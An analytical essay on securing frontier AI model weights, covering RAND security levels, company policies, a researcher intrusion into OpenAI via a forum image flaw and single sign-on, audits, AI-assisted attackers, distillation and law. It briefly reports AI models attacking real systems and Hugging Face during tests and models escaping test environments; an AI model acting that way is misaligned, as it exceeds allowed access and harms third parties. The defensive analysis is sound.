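According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough to protect the weights of models as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, or anything stronger. It put sophisticated insiders "out of scope" for its current safeguards, along with state hackers who use novel chains of zero-days. In such a chain, each undiscovered flaw gets the attacker far enough to use the next one.

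A company can meet SL3 without defending against state hackers, but excluding sophisticated insiders is harder to reconcile with SL3 because RAND's example of an insider was a senior member of the research team.

When Anthropic first excluded "sophisticated" insiders, in May 2025, it defined them as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can ask for more access. If the August report used the word in the same way, Anthropic was not claiming to be safe from the employees best placed to steal a model. This supports Rosen's judgement without depending on what RAND could see from outside.

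A company that calls an attacker out of scope is limiting what it promises, but its defences may still stop many such attackers. Anthropic's two-party authorization, for example, would hinder a dishonest engineer whether or not the company claims to be safe from one. A cautious company may also promise less than a careless one.

Anthropic added that no frontier developer, including itself, meets the standard it described. That standard includes resistance to state hackers with novel zero-days, which is well beyond SL3, so the statement does not mean that nobody has reached SL3. Anthropic also has no access to its competitors' internal systems, so its statement about them has the same weakness that it found in RAND's reviews.

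In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, when a model develops most of its abilities. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

Six weeks is long enough to finish some work already under way, such as moving staff to new login rules or closing unused accounts. It is probably too short to replace the research software that gives people full access to the weights. The delay also doesn't protect the weights of existing models, which still rely on the company's current defences.

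### What five companies have promised

Most leading developers now publish safety policies that include security commitments. The companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version it describes.

| Company and policy | Scale it uses for security | Attackers it names |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024, amended May 2025) | Its own AI Safety Levels (ASL) | Most non-state groups, ordinary employees and untargeted state hacking |
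| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Its own "High" and "Critical" standards | No specific class |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | RAND's security levels | Those in RAND's definitions |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Its own risk categories | No specific class |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | None | A motivated non-state actor |

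Of these five documents, only Google DeepMind's assigns RAND levels to models. It recommends SL3 for a model that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for one that could fully automate it. It recommends a lower level, SL2, for models that could help people make biological weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind used its own five-step security scale in May 2024 and moved to RAND's levels in February 2025, which made its intentions easier to compare with an outside standard. But the company also wrote that adopting the measures may depend on whether other developers do the same, because one company's security benefits society less if others leave similar models unguarded. This reasoning holds if a thief wants any capable model and will take the least protected one, but it is a poor excuse for weak security at a company whose model is well ahead of the rest, since a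 thief can't get the same abilities elsewhere.

Anthropic's "ASL-3" is easy to confuse with RAND's "SL3". The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, listed specific measures for ASL-3, including central storage of weights, decoys, controls requiring several people, and limits on how much each login could use a model. Anthropic based the list on a draft of RAND's report. In October 2024 it replaced most of these details with the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it named included organized cybercriminals, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. The goal excluded about ten non-state groups with resources like a state's, and state programs that specifically targeted Anthropic.

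It is debatable whether this weakened the policy. The new text committed Anthropic to fewer specific measures but was clearer about which attackers the company had to stop. A fixed list can also tie a company to measures that turn out to be useless, while missing the route a thief actually uses. But an outsider can check whether a company has installed decoys much more easily than whether it is "highly protected", so a goal of this kind needs an independent audit. The policy left many details of the audits open.

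In May 2025, Anthropic weakened ASL-3 with an amendment that removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to address. About a week later, it announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place for Claude Opus 4. It said these protections included more than 100 security controls, among them limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. That number can't be compared with RAND's 262, since the two organizations may have counted differently.

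In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It dropped its earlier promise to stop training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place first, and it committed to publishing regular risk reports. The promise would have constrained Anthropic more than the reports do if the company had kept it even when that was to its disadvantage. Unlike the promise, the reports give outsiders a description of what the company thinks is wrong with its security.

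OpenAI's policy requires a "High" standard of security for models that reach its "High" threshold of dangerous ability. It describes that standard through general practices, such as defence in depth, access management and independent audits, but doesn't specify how strong an attacker the company has to stop. For models at the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI committed to halting development until it had worked out what security would be adequate. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

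*Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that OpenAI's policy accepts that models used only by its own staff may need more security than the ones it sells, and treats this as an exception among company policies. The newsletter argues that security for internal models should, at a minimum, be able to stop attackers in OC4, one class above those SL3 is designed for. Internal models are often a company's most capable, and a policy that applies only at release would leave their weights less protected for months.

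OpenAI has revealed more about its practices than its policy requires. In June 2024 it described how it protected research weights: several people had to approve access to the storage, the storage was not directly connected to the public internet, and the network let data out only to approved destinations. These measures resemble parts of RAND's SL3 benchmark, but the description came from OpenAI, which has grown a great deal since then.

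In its policy, Meta promises to protect its riskiest models against hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. It can therefore reject a security measure as too expensive without breaking this promise. Meta has also published the weights of many of its models, and SL3 cannot protect weights that are already public.

xAI went from an intention to a claim. In a draft of February 2025 it planned security good enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its models, and by August 2025 it stated that it had achieved this. A criminal syndicate is certainly a motivated non-state actor, so the claim covers half of SL3, but the policy doesn't make clear whether it also covers employees. xAI published little evidence for it. In May 2025 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had exposed a key on the code-sharing site GitHub, and that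 for about two months anyone who found it could have used dozens of the company's private models. The key gave access to the models' answers and not to their weights, but a company with good control of its credentials would have cancelled it much sooner.

### Three researchers inside OpenAI

In September 2026 the security company Hacktron described how three of its researchers got into OpenAI's internal systems. Rao (2026) noted in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that the work was part of a bug-hunting program. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) presented the case as a sign of how vulnerable frontier developers are.

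*Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) describes the chain of attacks, which researchers Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini started at OpenAI's public help forum. The forum runs on Discourse, software that processes uploaded images with outside code called libheif. A specially made image could trigger a flaw in that code and give the attacker control of the forum's server.

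The server would have been of limited value by itself, but people logged in to it with their OpenAI accounts. A flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on system let the researchers use the forum to get into those people's accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Some of them were OpenAI employees, and one employee's Codex account was connected to the company's internal code on GitHub.

To prove what they could do, the researchers told Codex to propose a harmless change to an internal code repository, and then stopped. They deliberately avoided looking at sensitive information. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they had taken over several employees' accounts and had gone from a first look to internal code in less than 72 hours.

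OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after Hacktron reported it and paid the team $6,500. The payment covered only the flaw in OpenAI's own systems, because its bounty program did not include testing the forum. According to a notice on Hacktron's website, above Pedhapati's *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI is working with Hacktron to find further vulnerabilities.

Bradbury describes access to a code repository but not to model weights. At a company with strong SL3 defences, an intruder with that access would still have to get a change past a second reviewer, reach the machines that hold the weights, find software that would release them, and send out roughly a terabyte without anyone noticing. The researchers did not attempt any of these steps, so their success doesn't show whether a criminal group could have got past the remaining barriers and stolen a model.

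The case is more informative about the early stages of a theft. Three people got from a public website to internal code with far fewer resources than RAND assumes for a criminal group in OC3. The 72 hours don't include all of their preparation, since the team had started looking for flaws at frontier AI companies a few months earlier. Even so, a criminal group with OC3's full budget could fund several failed attempts to get in by other routes before finding this one.

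An intruder with more time could also have used the code. Source code can reveal how internal systems work, who maintains them and sometimes a password that someone forgot to remove. In the 2022 LastPass breach, the thieves first stole source code and technical documents, then used that information to target an engineer who could decrypt customers' backups. RAND's 2024 SL3 benchmark requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code, but that rule does not stop anyone from reading it.

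Several measures in the 2024 benchmark are directly relevant to the chain of attacks. A company reducing its attack surface would ask whether a help forum needs to accept unusual image formats. It would also keep accounts used on a public forum separate from accounts that can reach internal code. Hardware security keys would not necessarily have helped, because a flaw in the login system can let an intruder in without a key. Single sign-on makes such a flaw especially damaging.

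OpenAI deserves credit for fixing the flaw quickly, 14 hours after someone reported it. But a thief would not have reported the flaw, so how long an intruder could have stayed inside unnoticed matters more for the security of the weights.

Two other break-ins also did not reach the weights. In 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and took details about the design of its technology, but did not reach the systems that held the code for its GPT models, according to Digital Trends. The group that used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without authorization in 2026 guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic named its other models, according to daily.dev's *Unauthorized users reportedly gain access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. These cases may mean that companies guard their weights better than the systems around them, or that the intruders weren't after the weights.

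### What a sound assessment needs

NIST's assessment guide, SP 800-53A, gives assessors three methods: examining, interviewing and testing. The next table illustrates how each could apply to one measure from RAND's 2024 SL3 benchmark, the rule that several people must approve each copy of the full weights.

| Method | What the assessor does | What the assessor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Reads the policy, inspects the settings of the approval software and compares the list of approved copies with the copies that exist | An unofficial way to copy the weights that appears in no document |
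| Interview | Asks engineers what they do when a copy is urgent and the second approver is asleep | A shortcut that staff have forgotten or prefer not to mention |
| Test | Tries to make a copy with only one approval, and then with an administrator's account | A flaw that appears only under conditions the assessor didn't try |

Each method makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. An engineer might mention in an interview that a backup program copies the weights every night without approval. The assessor can then look at the program's settings and test whether a person could start it by hand.

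An incident at Anthropic shows why agreements need to be checked in practice. Axios reported in *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) that three of the company's models attacked real systems during security tests because a "misunderstanding" with an outside evaluator had left the models with internet access. Someone reading the test plan might have concluded that the models were offline, but trying to open a web page from inside the test environment would have revealed the mistake within seconds.

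NIST also asks assessors to decide how deep and how broad their work should be, and each can be basic, focused or comprehensive. For depth, a basic test of an approval system checks whether it behaves as its documents describe, while a comprehensive test uses detailed knowledge of the system's internal structure to look for ways to bypass it. Breadth concerns how many machines, accounts and people the assessor checks.

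A small sample can easily miss a serious problem. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts that can reach systems near the weights, and ten of them have more access than they should. An assessor who checks 50 accounts at random has about a 60 percent chance of finding none of the ten. Checking about 260 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A thief needs only one of the ten, so the assessor should use software to check every account where possible and sample only for questions that need human judgement, such as whether a manager had good reason to grant the access.

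The scope of an SL3 assessment matters as much as its depth. The assessment has to cover every place that holds a copy of the weights, including cloud companies' data centres, and every ordinary system from which somebody could reach them. OpenAI's bug bounty program excluded the help forum, which is where Hacktron got in. The assessor should also be free to add systems to the assessment, since the company is likely to leave out those it has forgotten about.

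Assessors must also be independent. NIST's CA-2(1), part of its moderate and high baselines, requires them to be free from conflicts of interest. Assessors have some incentive to give good results to the companies that pay them, though auditors in many industries are paid this way and still sometimes report bad news. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in advisers including the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. That work covered one incident, but a company that claims to meet SL3 needs the same scrutiny of all its defences before an incident happens.

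A reviewer without this kind of access can judge a company too harshly. Companies have good reasons not to publish the location of their decoys, the thresholds of their alarms or the exact limits on outgoing data, so outsiders may not see some of the best controls. Former employees and old documents may also describe weaknesses that the company has since fixed. Anthropic implied in its reply to the *Financial Times* that it had been misjudged in this way.

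Outsiders can also overrate a company's security. They see the policy that requires two approvals but not the emergency account that bypasses it, and they may not hear about past breaches. In April 2023, OpenAI told its employees and board about that year's break-in but did not tell the public or the FBI, and the news came out only the following year. KQED makes a similar point about models that escape from their test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers to have disclosed such failures, but the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI doesn't prove that they have had none. Ranking companies by their known incidents would therefore favor those that disclose fewer of them.

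For these reasons, the reported rating of OpenAI and Anthropic could be wrong in either direction. The evidence that Anthropic falls short is stronger than the evidence that OpenAI does, because Anthropic has said it does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders. This doesn't mean OpenAI is more secure, since it may only have been less explicit about which attackers it expects to stop.

A full assessment would create a security risk, because the assessor's report would list the company's weaknesses in detail and a criminal group would pay well for a copy. Companies can reasonably keep the report confidential, but they could still let the assessor publish the date, the systems covered, the methods used and whether the company's defenses against both hackers and insiders met SL3.

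## Is SL3 enough against states and AI-assisted attackers?

SL3 is not enough against a state determined to steal a model, because RAND designed it to stop weaker attackers. It should still stop many criminal groups, although AI has probably made some of them stronger than RAND assumed in 2024. Even if the weights are secure, rivals can catch up by stealing a developer's research methods, training on its model's answers, or downloading an open-weight model that is nearly as good.

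### States and the limits of SL3

States have more use for stolen weights than most criminals do. A criminal group has to make money from the model, and it needs expensive chips to run the model at scale. A government can use the model for espionage, military planning or its own AI research, and may already own the chips.

States can also attack repeatedly. According to RAND's definition of OC4, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, the most cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 such operations a year. If a state aimed four at one developer, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 34 percent with defences that stop 90 percent of independent attempts, and 94 percent with defences that stop half.

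RAND designed SL4 for these operations and SL5 for the few that the most capable states treat as top priorities. In the table, the SL3 and SL4 columns and the numbers of layers follow RAND's 2024 benchmarks. The other SL5 measures come from the separate SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Ten professionals with $1 million, or an insider | 100 people with $10 million and a state's help | 1,000 people with $1 billion and access built up over decades |
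| Independent security layers | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Limit on outgoing data | Software can enforce it | Hardware enforces it | A physical limit around each group of machines that holds weights |
| Encryption of weights in memory | Not required | Required when available | Built into the AI chips, which don't rely on the host computer |

A company moving from SL3 to SL4 stops relying on software for its most important barriers, because a state can find flaws in almost any large program. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that, at the matching level for research know-how, software assurances and general-purpose hardware "should no longer be trusted" at critical points. SL4 also has to deal with attacks that RAND's experts judged in 2024 to be beyond a criminal group, such as getting a spy hired.

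### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard shows how much further a company would have to go. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, published the first draft in March 2026. The task force's technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier AI companies. The draft acknowledges contributions from OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO.

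The draft contains 43 controls in ten of the NIST catalogue's families, far fewer than the 262 in RAND's SL3 framework, because Thiergart and colleagues included only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce. They write that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, which they plan to map in later versions. They aim to give companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could activate it within six months of deciding it needs that protection.

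The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. It contains "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that hold the weights. The company trains, fine-tunes and runs the model in these enclaves, and researchers study its internals there. An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, so researchers can't experiment by typing commands. They do more exploratory work elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

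Each enclave has to fit in a single building. The amount of data that can leave it is physically limited, and the company has to carry anything larger between sites on encrypted storage devices. This could rule out training one model across several data centres, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout the run. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could instead exchange updates once a day by courier.

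The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold highly classified information. They have no ordinary windows, and shielding keeps radio signals from escaping. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest of five levels of company clearance needs an escort. Data traveling between buildings on the isolated network passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose it.

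Some of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet. The chips should protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host computer or physically tampers with the hardware. But the memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial chipmakers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so AI companies have to influence chip designs long before they need the chips.

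The draft also leaves major questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to find a state's agents and whether long-distance links can be secure against a state at all. It calls for companies to screen all incoming data for content designed to manipulate their models, although no current method reliably detects such content from sophisticated attackers.

### Why start with SL3?

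The best reply to the objection about states is that a company can reach SL3 much sooner than the higher levels, and needs most of it to reach them anyway. Dual authorization and an insider threat program, for example, appear in both SL3 and the SL5 Standard. A company also has to know where every copy of its weights is before it can move them into enclaves, and has to get researchers used to working without unrestricted access before it can forbid them to run unsigned code.

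SL3 has some value against states too. A government that can get in with a stolen password has no reason to use a rare zero-day or risk exposing an agent. Good basic defences force it to use more resources on each theft, and even a powerful intelligence agency has a limited number of skilled people. The benefit is smallest for the models that most need protection, since a state will make the extra effort to steal a model it badly wants.

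The argument that SL3 is a foundation holds better for habits and procedures than for buildings and chips. A company can't easily turn a connected data centre into a shielded one with no outside connection, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that such capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". A company that finishes SL3 before planning for SL5 may find its newest data centres unsuitable. It makes more sense to put the SL3 controls in place now while ordering the parts of SL5 that take longest to arrive.

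One narrow version of SL5 may be available sooner. RAND judged in August 2026 that developers could build its highly secure data centres with proven technology, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. But these centres only run finished models, and it is harder to protect a model while hundreds of researchers are still changing it. Thiergart and colleagues have that harder problem in mind, since they expect SL5 to be used mainly at a company close to automating AI research, where a model may be worth more used in the company's own laboratory than sold to customers.

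Companies will probably need government help at these levels. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that developers may have to seek advice from their country's intelligence and security agencies, especially for SL4 and SL5. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) goes further, calling the security of frontier developers a national security responsibility. But government involvement doesn't guarantee good security. According to Gizmodo, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, left passwords for its internal systems on GitHub, possibly for about six months.

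A realistic exercise could show how well SL3 protects against a state. A government team with OC4 resources would spend a year using every legal method to try to steal a decoy file the size of a frontier model from a company that meets SL3. If the team succeeded quickly and without setting off an alarm, SL3 would offer little more than a delay. If the team had to use its most valuable tools, or the company caught it several times, the case for SL3 would be much stronger. Intelligence agencies may already know the answer from real operations, but they have little reason to publish it.

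### Does a criminal group with AI still fit OC3?

RAND's experts estimated in 2024 what ten experienced professionals could do in several months with $1 million. AI systems can now do part of that work. If a small group can use them to do what once took a much larger one, the estimates are too low and SL3 may no longer keep out the criminals it is meant to stop.

*AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a February 2026 case in which an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to attack devices on a wide scale. The attacker reportedly got into several of them with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The case shows that AI can increase an amateur's reach, but the devices had weak passwords and no second login step. A company at SL3, or even SL2, should already have closed that route.

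GAO's other case, from June 2026, is a greater concern for SL3. Attackers built a laboratory in which several AI agents looked for new techniques in published security research, tried them in test environments and reported the results. The agents also tested malicious code against different security products, so that the attackers could refine it until the products missed it. SL3 relies on software that detects unusual activity, and this method lets attackers search with little effort for activity that the software misses.

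In May 2026, Google reported a zero-day that attackers had probably developed with AI. A single probable case doesn't show that criminal groups have a steady supply of zero-days, which RAND's experts considered fairly unlikely in 2024. But access to zero-days was once among the clearest differences between well-funded states and everyone else, so more cases like this would quickly undermine the scale.

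Security researchers have made similar progress with AI. The three Hacktron researchers who got into OpenAI's internal code used Claude to help them. Rescorla (2026) concludes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that existing models can mount sophisticated cyberattacks. Criminals can also use open-weight models, which don't require an account that a company might close. Forkast describes one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, as able to help develop attacks "without pushback".

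By a rough calculation, AI would have to make each criminal in an OC3 group about 20 times as productive for the group to match the labour of an OC4 operation. The group has five person-years of labour, if "several months" means six, and the operation has 100. A 20-fold gain is a lot to expect across a whole operation, but it may be possible in searching code, writing convincing messages or testing stolen passwords, which a group can run on many machines at once.

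RAND's definitions cover AI-assisted attackers because they classify an operation by how many professionals it is comparable to, not by how many people take part. If three criminals with AI can do what 100 specialists could do in 2024, their operation belongs in OC4. A developer could then meet RAND's definition of SL3 and still lose its weights to a small criminal group.

But AI doesn't give a gang a state's legal cover, its power to intercept communications or its network of agents built up over decades. AI-generated video may help an impostor through a job interview, but somebody still has to do the job and avoid suspicion. A criminal group with good AI may therefore be close to OC4 at hacking but still at OC3 in the physical world, so a company at SL3 would do well to adopt SL4's measures against hacking first, such as hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data.

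Some SL3 measures hold up better than others against this kind of attacker. A hardware security key won't work on a fake website, however convincing the message that led the employee there. A cap on outgoing data slows a thief regardless of skill, provided the thief can't change the cap. Measures that assume attackers work at human speed are more vulnerable. RAND's 2024 benchmark allows seven days for critical updates on production systems, which is too long if an AI system can study the fix and build an attack on the old version within hours.

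### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders use AI too. GAO found that generative AI helps them look for flaws in source code and sort through large amounts of network data. AI developers are better placed than most companies to benefit, because they have their strongest models before anyone else and can read all of their own code, which outsiders usually can't.

But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Imagine a program with 100 flaws. The defender's AI finds 90, and the attacker's AI, working independently, also has a 90 percent chance of finding any given flaw. If the company fixes all 90 in time, ten remain and the attacker will find about nine. If it fixes only 60, 40 remain and the attacker will find about 36, though one may be enough. Faster repair therefore matters as much as better detection, and repair still involves testing, approvals and sometimes waiting for a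 supplier.

Using AI for defence also gives attackers new targets. GAO lists this among the drawbacks, along with cost and a shortage of staff who understand the tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access can reveal restricted information to employees who aren't allowed to see it. An attacker who takes over such an assistant could use it to get the same information.

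AI could give the advantage to either attackers or defenders, and GAO reports that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do for either. According to Gizmodo, leading intelligence agencies said in June 2026 that catastrophic AI-driven cyberattacks were months rather than years away, but this is a forecast, so it doesn't settle which side has the advantage.

A controlled trial would give a better answer. Researchers could build several copies of a network that meets SL3 and hire teams of ten professionals to attack them, giving current AI models to only some of the attackers and some of the defenders. If attackers with AI succeeded much more often than those without it, even against defenders who also had it, RAND would need to redefine SL3 or tell organizations targeted by criminals to aim for SL4. A cheaper first step would be for RAND to ask its experts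 to rescore the attack routes from its 2024 report.

### What if someone steals the methods instead?

Protecting a model's weights does not protect the knowledge of how to produce them, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "algorithmic insights". This includes model designs, training methods and tricks for running models efficiently. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

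Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model at once but gets only that model. A stolen insight, such as a training method, can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but using it takes computing power, data and skilled engineers. A rival company or a state would therefore benefit more from it than a typical criminal group, although criminals could sell it to someone with those resources.

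Insights are also much harder to contain, because an egress limit can't stop an idea that fits in a sentence. Of the 44 attack vectors in the study, six are specific to insights, including former employees, people who coax information out of researchers, and somebody looking over a researcher's shoulder. Experts at the study's workshop worried most about human contact of this kind. They also thought that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit several routes, because these depend on the defender's mistakes.

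The study's five insight security levels (ISLs) each correspond to one of the five classes of attacker, and each builds on the measures for protecting weights. The main additional safeguard is compartmentalization, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it.

| Level | How the company divides knowledge | Examples of other measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal division | Alarms on important devices |
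| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it | Training and exit procedures for staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of authorized people | No personal devices for AI research, labels on sensitive files |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Strict travel rules, shielding against radio signals |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments | No remote work, living quarters on site |

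ISL3 is demanding but compatible with ordinary corporate work. At ISL5, researchers may live at their workplace and be unable to discuss a problem with the colleague most likely to solve it. The experts generally agreed that strong security is necessary and very burdensome, but disagreed about whether the insights are valuable enough to justify the burden. Most probably aren't, since many will soon be public or obsolete. The exceptions are methods that would give a rival a lasting advantage.

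Securing the weights is less useful if training methods leak, but it still helps. A rival that steals the methods still has to pay for the training, which takes time and leaves signs such as large purchases of chips. The length of the delay depends on how long a method stays secret and how soon others discover it independently. Companies could help measure this by recording when they first used an important method and when a competitor first published or adopted it.

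### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also learn from a model without stealing anything from inside the company. In distillation, a developer asks one model many questions and trains another on the answers. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models. The concern is competitors that use false identities to get around a service's rules.

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA jointly warned about distillation by six companies based in China: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. The Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

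*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains how these campaigns work. The rival asks the American model to write training examples, show its reasoning, remove errors from other data, or grade the rival model's attempts at a problem. One network used more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, with new ones replacing those the provider closed. During one campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

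Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges by three of the companies, and an outside researcher estimated that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes, roughly the size of a model with one trillion weights. The text leaves through the public service as answers to paying customers, so a limit strict enough to stop it would also shut down the business.

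CNAS says each company's share of this was larger "by orders of magnitude" than the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used at one stage of training its R1 model. That is an exaggeration, because an equal split among the three companies would give each between 50 and 133 billion tokens, or eight to 21 times as much. It is still a large amount of high-quality training material.

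Nobody has measured how much distillation helped. CNAS argues that such well-run companies would not spend so much on something that didn't work, which is a reasonable inference but is little guide to the size of the benefit. Chinese models come closest to American ones on tests of programming and science. Distillation could explain this, but so could a decision to concentrate on profitable skills. A direct test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments could at least show which skills transfer well.

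RAND included distillation among its attack routes in 2024, but stolen weights are still worth more to an attacker. A distiller needs a good model to start with and enough chips to train it, and gets an imperfect copy of some abilities, while someone who steals the weights has the whole model immediately. Distillation also requires the model's answers, which a rival can't buy while the developer keeps the model internal. During that period, securing the weights and research methods matters most.

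### How much time do secure weights buy?

Other developers eventually catch up even without theft or distillation. Sytsma's RAND study, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), models how more actors find an ability worth acquiring as it becomes cheaper to reproduce. Controls therefore weaken over time even if nobody relaxes them. Export controls and similar measures delay the spread of an ability only for a limited time, and the same reasoning applies to weight security.

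Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and better algorithms keep cutting the cost of matching it by a factor of three each year.

| Years later | Cost of training an equal model |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion |
| 1 | $333 million |
| 2 | $111 million |
| 4 | $12 million |
| 6 | $1.4 million |

After about six years, the cost is close to the entire budget RAND assumes for an OC3 operation. Cheaper chips would shorten this period, while keeping new algorithms secret would lengthen it.

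Criminals don't have to wait six years if another developer pays for the training and publishes the weights. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence to give any foreign person access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to Khawam, Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide. About a week after Fable returned, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which performed similarly on benchmarks (Francis 2026, Palladium Magazine). Anyone could download K3, which Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) describes as cheap, good at coding and lacking in guardrails.

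Guarding a closed model's weights achieves little if an open-weight model can already do the same dangerous things. But the best open-weight models are still some months behind the leading closed ones, and a thief who steals a new closed model avoids that wait. Benchmark scores may also understate the gap. CNAS observes that Chinese models lag further behind on tests of abstract reasoning than on tests of programming.

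Suppose a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it six months after the release. Preventing a theft on the first day of internal use would keep that level of ability from the thief for nine months. Preventing one on the day of release would keep it from them for six months, and preventing one a year after release would not delay them at all. This is a reason to apply SL3 as soon as training produces a capable model, and to spend less on guarding old ones.

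The delay is probably longer for some abilities than for others. An open-weight model might match a closed one at writing software within a few months but take much longer to match its ability to help with biological weapons. Developers and governments could measure this by giving both kinds of model the same tests of dangerous abilities. Little data exists for this comparison so far. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four of its proposed standards for evaluation, while most met none.

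A few months can be valuable if people use them. A software company with early access to a model that finds flaws could fix its products before criminals get a similar one. Sytsma recommends using the time to control the other things a person needs to cause harm, because these may stay scarce after the models are widely available. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus, for example, still needs laboratory equipment and genetic material, and the companies that sell them can check who is buying.

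## Should SL3 be required by law?

The law should require developers of the most dangerous models to withstand the attackers described in SL3, but it should not mandate RAND's 262 controls. A company could use the controls it had met as evidence that it satisfies the requirement, or prove this another way if it had better ideas. No current law names SL3. The European Union comes closest to RAND's definition. American states mostly require companies to describe their own security, and several bills in Congress could go further.

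### What the law already requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". SL3 also covers both insiders and outsiders, but the law doesn't specify how skilled or well funded the attackers are, so a company could comply by describing defences that stop only amateurs.

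California's SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a developer wrote in its framework that it meets SL3, California could penalize it for failing to do so, which also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

Under SB 53's reporting rules, the theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that discovered its weights had been secretly copied might not have to tell the state. To judge whether SL3 defences work, a regulator needs to hear about thefts before anyone is hurt.

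New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 called for protections against misuse and unauthorized access "including by sophisticated actors", which would have given a court some idea of which attackers the protections had to address. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect on the same day. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* says the Act requires large developers to adopt safeguards for their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access. This is stronger than a duty to describe safeguards. But the requirement lists harms rather than the kinds of attacker the safeguards must stop, and almost any safeguard reduces those harms a little.

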